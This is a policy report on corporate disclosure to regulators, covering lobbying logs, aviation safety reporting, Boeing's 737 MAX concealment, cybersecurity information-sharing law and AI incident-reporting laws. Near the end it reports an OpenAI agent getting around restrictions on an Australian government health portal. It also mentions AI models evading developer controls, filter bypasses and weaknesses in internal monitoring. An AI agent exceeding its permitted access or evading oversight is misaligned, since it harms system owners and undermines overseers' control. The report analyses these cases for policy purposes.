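Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant link between rule changes and meetings attended only by public interest groups, and concluded that these groups did not seem to have the same influence as industry. However, the estimate for public interest groups, about 5 points per meeting, was higher than the estimate for industry, though too imprecise to rule out zero. The study is therefore good evidence that rules changed more after industry lobbied alone, but it provides little evidence that public interest groups were ignored.

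Haeder and Yackee's study also doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the changes, as they acknowledge. A badly drafted rule might attract lobbyists and need rewriting anyway. They tried to account for this by controlling for a rule's length, its economic significance and how often the office had already reviewed it. Their measure shows how much the text changed, but not whether the rule became stricter or weaker.

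One of Haeder and Yackee's examples shows how little a log entry may contain. The union for administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration met White House officials about a rule that would have taken the scheduling of hearings away from judges. The published rule made the compulsory scheduling program a three-year pilot. The union gave officials no documents at the meeting, so Haeder and Yackee had to look for its likely arguments in comments its members had sent the agency earlier. They learned more about a rule on asthma drugs because one lobbying group had left a document asking for a delay. The final rule gave an often-used drug another year.

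The log does not seem to have driven lobbyists away over time. An earlier study, based largely on data from the 1990s, found a similar rate of lobbying. But there was no log before 1993, so nobody can tell whether contact fell when logging began. The log may also have missed lobbyists who reached White House officials early. The order covered contacts about rules under review, but those officials could also give agencies informal advice while they were still drafting a rule.

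Industry representatives made up 65% of participants in the meetings and public interest groups 12%, according to *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the office. Officials met anyone who asked, so the gap probably had more to do with who could afford to send people to Washington than with officials turning anyone away.

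### Meetings on the Volcker rule

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and left regulators to write many of the details. Soon afterward, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation voluntarily began to log their meetings about the law.

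In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec used these logs to count contacts about the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Her count covers July 2010 to October 11, 2011, when regulators proposed the rule's text. People outside government can rarely see who influences a regulation at this early stage.

| Who met the regulators | Contacts | Share |
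|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78.0% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Industry trade groups, lobbyists and advisers | 33 | 7.3% |
| Public interest, labor, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Two senators who sponsored the rule, Paul Volcker, and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

The financial industry accounted for 93.1% of the 450 contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as everyone outside the industry combined (31).

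Krawiec counted each organization that attended a meeting, so the 450 contacts were not 450 separate meetings. A bank and its law firm attending the same meeting could count as two contacts. In April 2011, for example, 27 representatives of financial institutions attended a single SEC meeting with a trade group. A month earlier, Goldman Sachs' chief executive had met the SEC's chairman and two of her senior staff with no other company present. That meeting counted as only one contact, although it surely gave Goldman more access than a seat among 27 would have. Nearly all the contacts with public interest and labor groups also took place in group meetings, so the 93.1% is a share of attendances and doesn't show how officials divided their time.

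Other counts also found a large imbalance, but it varied between agencies. Common Dreams (2012) published figures from the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government nonprofit, for the first two years of the logs. Groups that favored reform accounted for about a third of the Treasury's 447 meetings with either side, but only 17 of the Federal Reserve's 410. Logs can reveal such differences even if they don't record what people discussed.

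Krawiec also found that large investors hardly appeared in the logs. She had expected them to defend the rule, because its sponsors had promoted it partly as a way to protect banks' customers from conflicts of interest. When they did appear, they mostly seemed to ask how the rule would affect their own business. Hedge funds might have welcomed limits on competing bank traders, but they too were mainly worried about how the rule would affect them. Regulators therefore heard less disagreement within the industry than press reports had suggested. A log of AI meetings could similarly show whether officials were hearing only from the largest developers.

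### What the bank logs recorded

All five agencies listed the date, time and format of each meeting and the names of those present. Beyond that, the level of detail varied widely, even within one agency. The Federal Reserve's entries were generally the most detailed and the CFTC's the least. Some entries recorded only that the parties had discussed the Volcker rule, which is about as little detail as in the shortest minutes in Brussels. Krawiec had to use the companies' separate public comment letters to infer what they probably said in the meetings. The Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks’ three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) left out the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation because their data were so poor.

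The agencies wrote these entries, so the vague ones are not evidence that banks had become guarded. An official with five meetings in a day may have written little about each.

Banks clearly kept meeting with regulators after the meetings became public. A few months after the logs began, regulators had recorded at least 510 meetings with lobbyists for 325 organizations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists’ efforts to shape it*. Elisse Walter, an SEC commissioner, told the newspaper that recent meetings had been "like the meetings we have always had". Her comment is useful because there are no earlier logs to compare with, but it is one official's impression. Dodd-Frank had also given companies an unusual number of rules to lobby about, which could have hidden a modest deterrent effect from publicity.

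*Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (Sunlight Foundation, 2012) reported that 20 large banks and banking associations averaged 12.5 logged meetings a week at three agencies over two years. Banks kept up their pace in the second year, but reform groups had fewer meetings. Publicity probably wasn't the reason, since these groups had welcomed the logs. An adviser at the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, had already told the Los Angeles Times that the reform side lacked the money and people to match the banks.

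### Requests and admissions

The more detailed entries mostly describe requests from companies. The investment firm BlackRock wanted an exemption from new limits on derivatives, and Ford's lending division wanted one for its vehicle loans. One CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton, complained that the same law firm had visited him three times in two weeks to make the same case for three different clients. Officials may have learned from these meetings how a rule would affect a business. But these companies, like those lobbying in Brussels, had good reason to speak even if the public could read about it.

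The closest thing to an admission is a January 2012 Federal Reserve entry described by Krawiec. The American Bankers Association told staff that some small banks had been surprised to learn that the Volcker rule might apply to them and that some could not comply by July. The association disclosed this even though it was slightly embarrassing for the banks and the Fed was publishing summaries. But the disclosure also supported the association's case for treating small banks more leniently. By contrast, a developer that reports a failed safeguard may give officials a reason to delay its product.

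None of these studies measured candor. A researcher would have to compare what a company told officials with what it knew at the time, and outsiders normally have no access to what it knew. Prosecutors could make that comparison in the Davis-Besse case because they had the plant's inspection videotape as well as its letters to the regulator.

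## Legal protection for volunteered safety information in aviation and cybersecurity

American law gives unusually strong protection to people in aviation who voluntarily report safety problems. Pilots use it heavily, but Boeing still withheld information about its 737 MAX airliner that might have prevented two crashes. Investigators were able to compare what Boeing told its regulator with what its employees knew because they obtained the company's internal messages. In cybersecurity, Congress let a similar protection lapse in 2025, the same year the government abolished a council where companies and officials met in private. Those two events offer a rare chance to see whether companies say less when they lose legal protection.

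### NASA as the recipient of pilots' reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks before and reported it to their employer. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA, no system existed for passing such detailed warnings to other airlines.

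The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect these reports, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA expected this role to discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), began operating on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

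Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers can send reports to ASRS. The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before they return the strip, and they keep no record of the name. They also remove company names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. ASRS can therefore publish the safety problem while keeping the source confidential, whereas the nuclear industry's event reports kept both from the public.

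The returned strip also proves that the pilot reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension. Under the conditions NASA lists, the violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must ordinarily have reported it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows the pilot is unqualified. If someone reports an accident or a crime to ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the name attached.

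General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) put the expected number of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that year 52% above the 2020 total. The increase is poor evidence that pilots had become more candid, because far fewer people flew in 2020. In 2025, ASRS was receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025).

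NASA was on course to send about 243 alerts in 2023 to organizations that could act on a hazard, roughly one for every 400 reports. Many of the other reports probably described ordinary mistakes by pilots who wanted the waiver. Pilots who report out of self-interest can still reveal a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, so their motive isn't a serious problem for the program.

NASA's *Supporting Statement* describes a similar system that the agency runs for railway workers, so the method can work outside aviation. It would be harder to apply to frontier AI because, while thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, only a few employees may know about a particular fault in an unreleased model. Removing names from a report might not hide who filed it.

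### Reports that airlines and the FAA both read

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee decides how to fix the problem, normally without punishing the employee. The lawyer Conklin warns that the program doesn't give employees blanket immunity. It generally excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

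Because the FAA sees these reports, people could request them under FOIA if they were not protected. In 2003, after publishing a proposal a year earlier and responding to comments, the agency issued an order designating them as protected from public disclosure. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) reproduces the order. The law behind the order requires the FAA to find that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering that type of information, and that receiving it helps the agency do its safety work. The FAA can still publish summaries that identify nobody, and it can disclose information to correct a hazard or pursue a crime.

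Protection under aviation law still depends on whether disclosure would have a chilling effect, a test that courts have dropped from FOIA's exemption for business information. The FAA decides this once for a whole category of reports, which gives employees more certainty than a decision about each document. But the decision is a prediction, and the FAA does not have to measure what happens to reporting afterward.

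The effect of disclosure on candor would be difficult to measure. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) recorded 1,072 Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports from 292 participating members in the first half of 2025. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, which ACSF suggested could reflect seasonal effects, better safety performance and possibly lower participation. If an AI developer reported fewer faults after a change in disclosure rules, officials would similarly struggle to tell whether its models had improved or its staff had become more guarded.

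Companies can also report their own violations. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) covers airlines and manufacturers that hold a production approval, such as Boeing. The FAA generally forgoes a fine if the company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. The program deals with apparent violations of FAA rules, though, and a worrying test result may not violate any.

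### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. It could push the nose down without pilot input, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

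In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the final report of its investigation. The report quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

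The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and that the pilot considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing paid these employees even though they were supposed to represent the regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

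In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed maneuvers. In November 2016 the two pilots learned that it could also operate at much lower speeds, including soon after takeoff, but they did not tell the group. The FAA then left MCAS out of its 2017 report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it.

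Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. The settlement came to more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The penalty matched what prosecutors estimated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A court dismissed the charge in November 2025 under a later agreement.

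The Justice Department acknowledged that Boeing employees who were not involved in the concealment had told FAA officials about the low-speed operation. Those officials were deciding whether the plane was airworthy, and the information did not reach the training group. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud, so his personal responsibility is less clear than the company's.

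Boeing and the FAA discussed all this privately, but as with Davis-Besse, the company still had a reason to keep quiet, in this case the cost of pilot training. A shared record of what Boeing told each part of the FAA could have exposed the contradiction, even if it was never published.

ASRS could not easily have made up for this before the first crash, because airline pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. In November 2018, after Boeing told airlines about the system, a captain sent ASRS a report calling the plane's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The captain was free to criticize the manufacturer, but the FAA already knew about the problem and let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

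Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without pilot input. It did not instead offer companies more confidentiality for volunteering this information.

### What the 2015 cybersecurity law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies much broader protection than ASRS offers pilots. It covers two types of information that a company shares for a cybersecurity purpose. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attacker's method or a security vulnerability. A "defensive measure" is a technique for detecting, preventing or reducing a threat. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

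The definition covers only some of what an AI developer might tell officials. The table applies it to invented examples, and a court might decide the harder ones differently.

| Information | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| The internet address from which hackers attacked the developer's servers | Yes |
| A security flaw that a model found in widely used software | Yes |
| A jailbreak that makes a model answer weapons questions | Doubtful, because it may not threaten the security of a computer system |
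| A test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Probably not |
| Employees' disagreement about whether to release a model | No |

Qualifying information is exempt from FOIA and similar state laws. The Act leaves agencies no discretion to release it under FOIA, so they do not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The government has cited the Act to withhold its AI review framework. Law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists other protections. Sharing information does not waive attorney-client privilege, an antitrust exemption lets companies share it with each other, and the government must keep proprietary information confidential. Companies that follow the Act's requirements are also protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

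Federal and state agencies may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. They can still use it to develop cybersecurity rules. A similar limit would address one of AI developers' main worries after the Anthropic episode, that officials could use what they learn to restrict a product. It might also prevent officials from stopping the release of a dangerous model when the only evidence of the danger came from its developer.

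The Act also exempts the sharing of threat information from the rules on ex parte contact. A telephone company that gave the FCC a threat indicator during a rulemaking would not have to file the public memo that the commission normally requires. Congress may have wanted to keep network weaknesses off the public record, but the exemption gives companies a reason to label as much of a conversation as they can "threat information."

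### The lapse in autumn 2025

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and the original term ended during a dispute over government funding.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to September 30, 2025 |
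| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under another short extension |

On November 23, 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* reported that the law was still due to expire on December 11. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

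The lapse did not prohibit sharing. Information that companies had shared before the lapse kept its protection, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The February renewal retroactively covered the gaps, but a company deciding in October 2025 whether to report an attack couldn't count on that.

About a month into the lapse in liability protections, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that information sharing was "holding steady". CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and separate from CAISI, the AI testing unit. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* had forecast an "immediate chilling effect" and quoted a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight".

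Andersen credited established relationships and the practical need to cooperate, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). His remark is somewhat credible because he was also urging Congress to renew the Act for ten years, and evidence of a sharp drop would have helped his case. But he also had reason to show that his agency was coping, and he gave no figures. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also described the effect as apparently limited and gave no data. The predicted collapse probably didn't happen, though a smaller decline could have gone unnoticed.

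Sharing can fall sharply even with full legal protection, as it did before the lapse. In 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal contributor stopped taking part. A later inspector general's report, described in GovCIO's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law*, found that CISA had no final plan for continuing the system. Technical arrangements and a few large contributors may therefore affect the volume of sharing more than the law does.

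Legal protection may matter more for newer programs without established relationships. Companies had less experience with GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, than with the older channels. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports a letter in which industry associations said the administration had made clear that GOLD EAGLE depended on the Act and would be fundamentally at risk without it. This is a prediction from groups that wanted the Act extended.

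### The end of the infrastructure council

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) protected conversations more than data. DHS created it in 2006 so that officials could meet groups of companies that run power grids, pipelines, water systems and other essential services. DHS exempted the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, DHS, 2023), so companies could give the government collective advice without opening their meetings to the public.

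In March 2025, DHS abolished CIPAC and several other bodies, including a board on AI safety and security, through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, called the committees unnecessary. A week later, business groups told Congress that ending CIPAC could reduce information sharing, according to CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*.

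The evidence of a chilling effect is stronger here than after the Act lapsed, because some companies reportedly changed their behavior. According to FDD (2026), a national security think tank, oil and gas leaders were so unsure what was still safe to disclose that they called off a meeting planned for the spring and kept a cybersecurity working group's findings from officials. Smart Cities Dive reports that several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials.

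Nobody had published these companies' conversations, and FACA still allowed some private meetings, but uncertainty about the rules seems to have been enough to make some companies hold back. An AI developer unsure whether its warnings would stay confidential might react the same way, even if officials had no plan to publish anything.

Other changes at the agencies make it hard to estimate how much of the decline in contact came from losing CIPAC. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of four infrastructure sectors and found that officials had canceled meetings, stopped attending industry events and forced out the companies' usual contacts. A company without a contact at an agency will share less information, whatever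 the disclosure rules are. None of these accounts compares the number of reports or meetings before and after CIPAC ended.

### The council's replacement

At the end of June 2026, DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), for an initial two years. It is exempt from FACA, and DHS's notices show that CIPAC was too, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* calls the exemption a key difference between them.

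The new framework lacks liability protections that companies relied on under CIPAC, according to Smart Cities Dive. Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares security warnings among health organizations, said the government needed to address the legal risks that often stop companies from discussing incidents.

CISA will also approve the councils' members, whereas companies chose their own representatives under CIPAC. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that membership shouldn't depend on being in an agency's good graces. A company that could lose its seat might hesitate to criticize the government's handling of an attack, even in private.

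ANCHOR-CI's council meetings will be closed, but CISA must post an agenda for each one, according to AFCEA, a professional association for defense and security technology. HIPAA Journal, however, reports that some meetings can be open. CISA had already posted agendas and meeting dates for some CIPAC groups in its *Energy Sector Working Groups Meeting Agendas*. Energy companies were among those that most valued CIPAC as a place for frank discussion, so they evidently could tolerate the public knowing when some of their groups met and what was on the agenda.

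## AI laws that require confidential safety reports

Some newer AI laws require companies to submit confidential reports on certain dangers, whereas legal protection for volunteered safety information, as in aviation and cybersecurity, still lets companies withhold it. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's is due to take effect in January 2027, and a bill in Congress would create a federal version. Compulsory reports make officials less dependent on what developers choose to say in meetings. But California's incident reporting requirement covers so few events that officials would still learn of most bad results only if a developer volunteered them.

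### What California requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. A California State Assembly analysis called the new approach "very light-touch". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

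The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties.

| What the company must produce | Which companies | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large | The public | Review every year |
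| A report on each new model | All, but only large ones must summarize their risk assessments | The public | By the model's release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| A report on a critical safety incident | All | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
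| A warning of imminent death or serious injury | All | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

A company can amend an incident report later, so it doesn't have to understand the cause before filing. It can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets and security, but it must usually explain the redactions.

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of what officials and developers discuss before a release. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens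 outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A filter that fails in a rarely used language would not meet this definition. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not count as a loss of control either, because it caused no known injuries. It might count as deception, depending on how OpenAI's models got past the company's controls.

A provision reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from California's Public Records Act. But state officials can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. After the Anthropic episode, a developer may worry more about this sharing than about journalists. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions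 Code* also requires the emergency office to report to the Legislature every year, starting on January 1, 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed.

The state attorney general enforces SB 53, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it appears to cover what a company tells officials in a private meeting. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption should protect an engineer who honestly reports an early result that turns out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer may still advise the engineer to say nothing.

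Employees can report a problem even if their company doesn't. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Their reports are also exempt from records requests.

### New York, Europe and models used internally

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act will require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The paper also describes the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signatories' reports on each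 model must also describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models.

Developers use their most capable models internally for their own code and research, sometimes before release. An unreleased model with a hidden flaw could, for example, corrupt the data that the company uses to train its next model. But neither California's law nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about these models.

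Charnock and colleagues propose a list covering the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of released models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

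One proposal would have a company report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changes significantly. The public would get a short summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details.

Even a candid company can't report a flaw it doesn't know about, and the paper also contains good examples of this limit. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI access to non-public versions of their filters. The government testers found ways around them, which the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards. A researcher at METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

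Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the models. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later compare the written record with the facts. That seems optimistic, given that the operator of Davis-Besse made false statements in its own written record.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four other sponsors. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees, with no further action listed as of September 9. Separately, the federal task force on AI oversight is considering whether to require incident reports.

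The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its language from California law but would require companies to report more incidents, and to report them sooner.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has facts that support a reasonable belief |
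| Loss of control of a model | Counts only if it causes death or injury | Always counts |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Counts only if it causes death or injury | Always counts |
| Protection of incident reports from records requests | Explicit exemption | No exemption in the reporting section |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

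The daily penalty could make a large difference. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example would get no technical help for reporting its fault. A confidential report would still cost it $2 million on average because of the risk of a leak. A single $1 million fine would not make silence cost more than reporting, even if the company were certain to pay it. With a daily fine of $1 million and a 50% chance of being caught, silence would cost more on average once the report was more than four days late.

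The Commerce Department would have to set up a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Members of the public could also submit reports. Only staff with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who opted in could see the reports. Starting in 2028, Congress would get an annual summary that named no company.

Section 4, which creates the reporting channel, does not limit how officials may use a report. Another section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer's report could supply the evidence. The Secretary would have to explain the factual basis for a suspension in writing, which might reassure developers a little. A ban on using reports this way would reassure them more, but it could leave officials unable to stop a danger they knew about.

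The bill's explicit FOIA exemption is in section 5, which covers assessments by outside organizations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed assessor. The assessor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

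This would help detect selective sharing. The assessor would also have a reason to report bad news. It would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The exemption covers assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that Commerce receives under section 5. It cites FOIA as a whole, which may be a drafting problem because the OPEN FOIA Act requires a specific reference to Exemption 3. A court might still honor Congress's obvious intention, but a developer's lawyers would probably want the citation fixed. Only FOIA's ordinary exemptions would protect incident reports, unless another part of the law covered them. Exemption 4 would probably protect many of these reports if Commerce promised confidentiality.

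### What the Latta amendment would shield

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed adding a section on AI risks to a larger bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would mainly let companies exchange information about serious AI risks, or agree to delay or limit a model, without violating the antitrust ban on collusion between competitors.

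Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction. The amendment would protect these notices from disclosure, along with any information derived from them that would reveal their substance. It cites Exemption 3 and leaves agencies no discretion to release this material.

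The amendment would not shield incident reports, test results sent to CAISI, or anything a developer said in a pre-deployment meeting. If two companies agreed to hold back a model because it could help build a biological weapon, their notice would be secret, but the amendment would not protect a warning about the same danger that one of them gave to CAISI.

The amendment would also let officials use the notices only to decide whether to seek a court order against collusion. A notice might contain a company's most candid account of a danger, but the antitrust officials who received it apparently couldn't pass it to the government's AI testers for use in their work. That restriction might encourage companies to write honest notices while keeping the information from the officials best able to act on it.

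### Companies' own promises

Companies have also promised in writing to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was how firmly and specifically a company committed to sharing information with other companies and governments.

| Score for information sharing | Companies |
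|---|---|
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| 25% | Meta, xAI, Cohere |
| 10% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver |
| 0% | Magic |

Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level. G42 promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI mentioned working with governments but didn't specify what it would share.

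The scores measure what companies wrote about sharing information, and a company may share more or less than it wrote. OpenAI scored 10%, yet it has given government testers access to its non-public filters. The criterion also combines sharing with governments and sharing with competitors, so the scores can't show which companies promised to share the most with governments.

Written promises are also easy to weaken. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August its framework said only that it "may" do so. SB 53 could encourage such wording because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and a promise that a company "may notify" officials is much harder to break than a promise to notify them within 24 hours.

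### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia is a rare test of whether a developer will tell a government about a fault the government hasn't noticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and opened non-public files. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a short article on a Russian-language technology site, dates the access to June 18 and reports that OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing its models' behavior.

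OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 about its agent's hack of a government health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and raised the incident with Sam Altman. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Albanese said no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

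The case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI reported an embarrassing failure that the government's systems had missed, so it might have escaped notice by keeping quiet. But the report came 84 days after the access, and if the August date is right, OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days. Nobody had proposed to publish its first conversation with Australian officials, so a publication rule doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI could still have expected the news to get out eventually, and it may have needed time to work out what its agent had done.

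Albanese announced the breach to the Australian public another 13 days later, on September 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government too.

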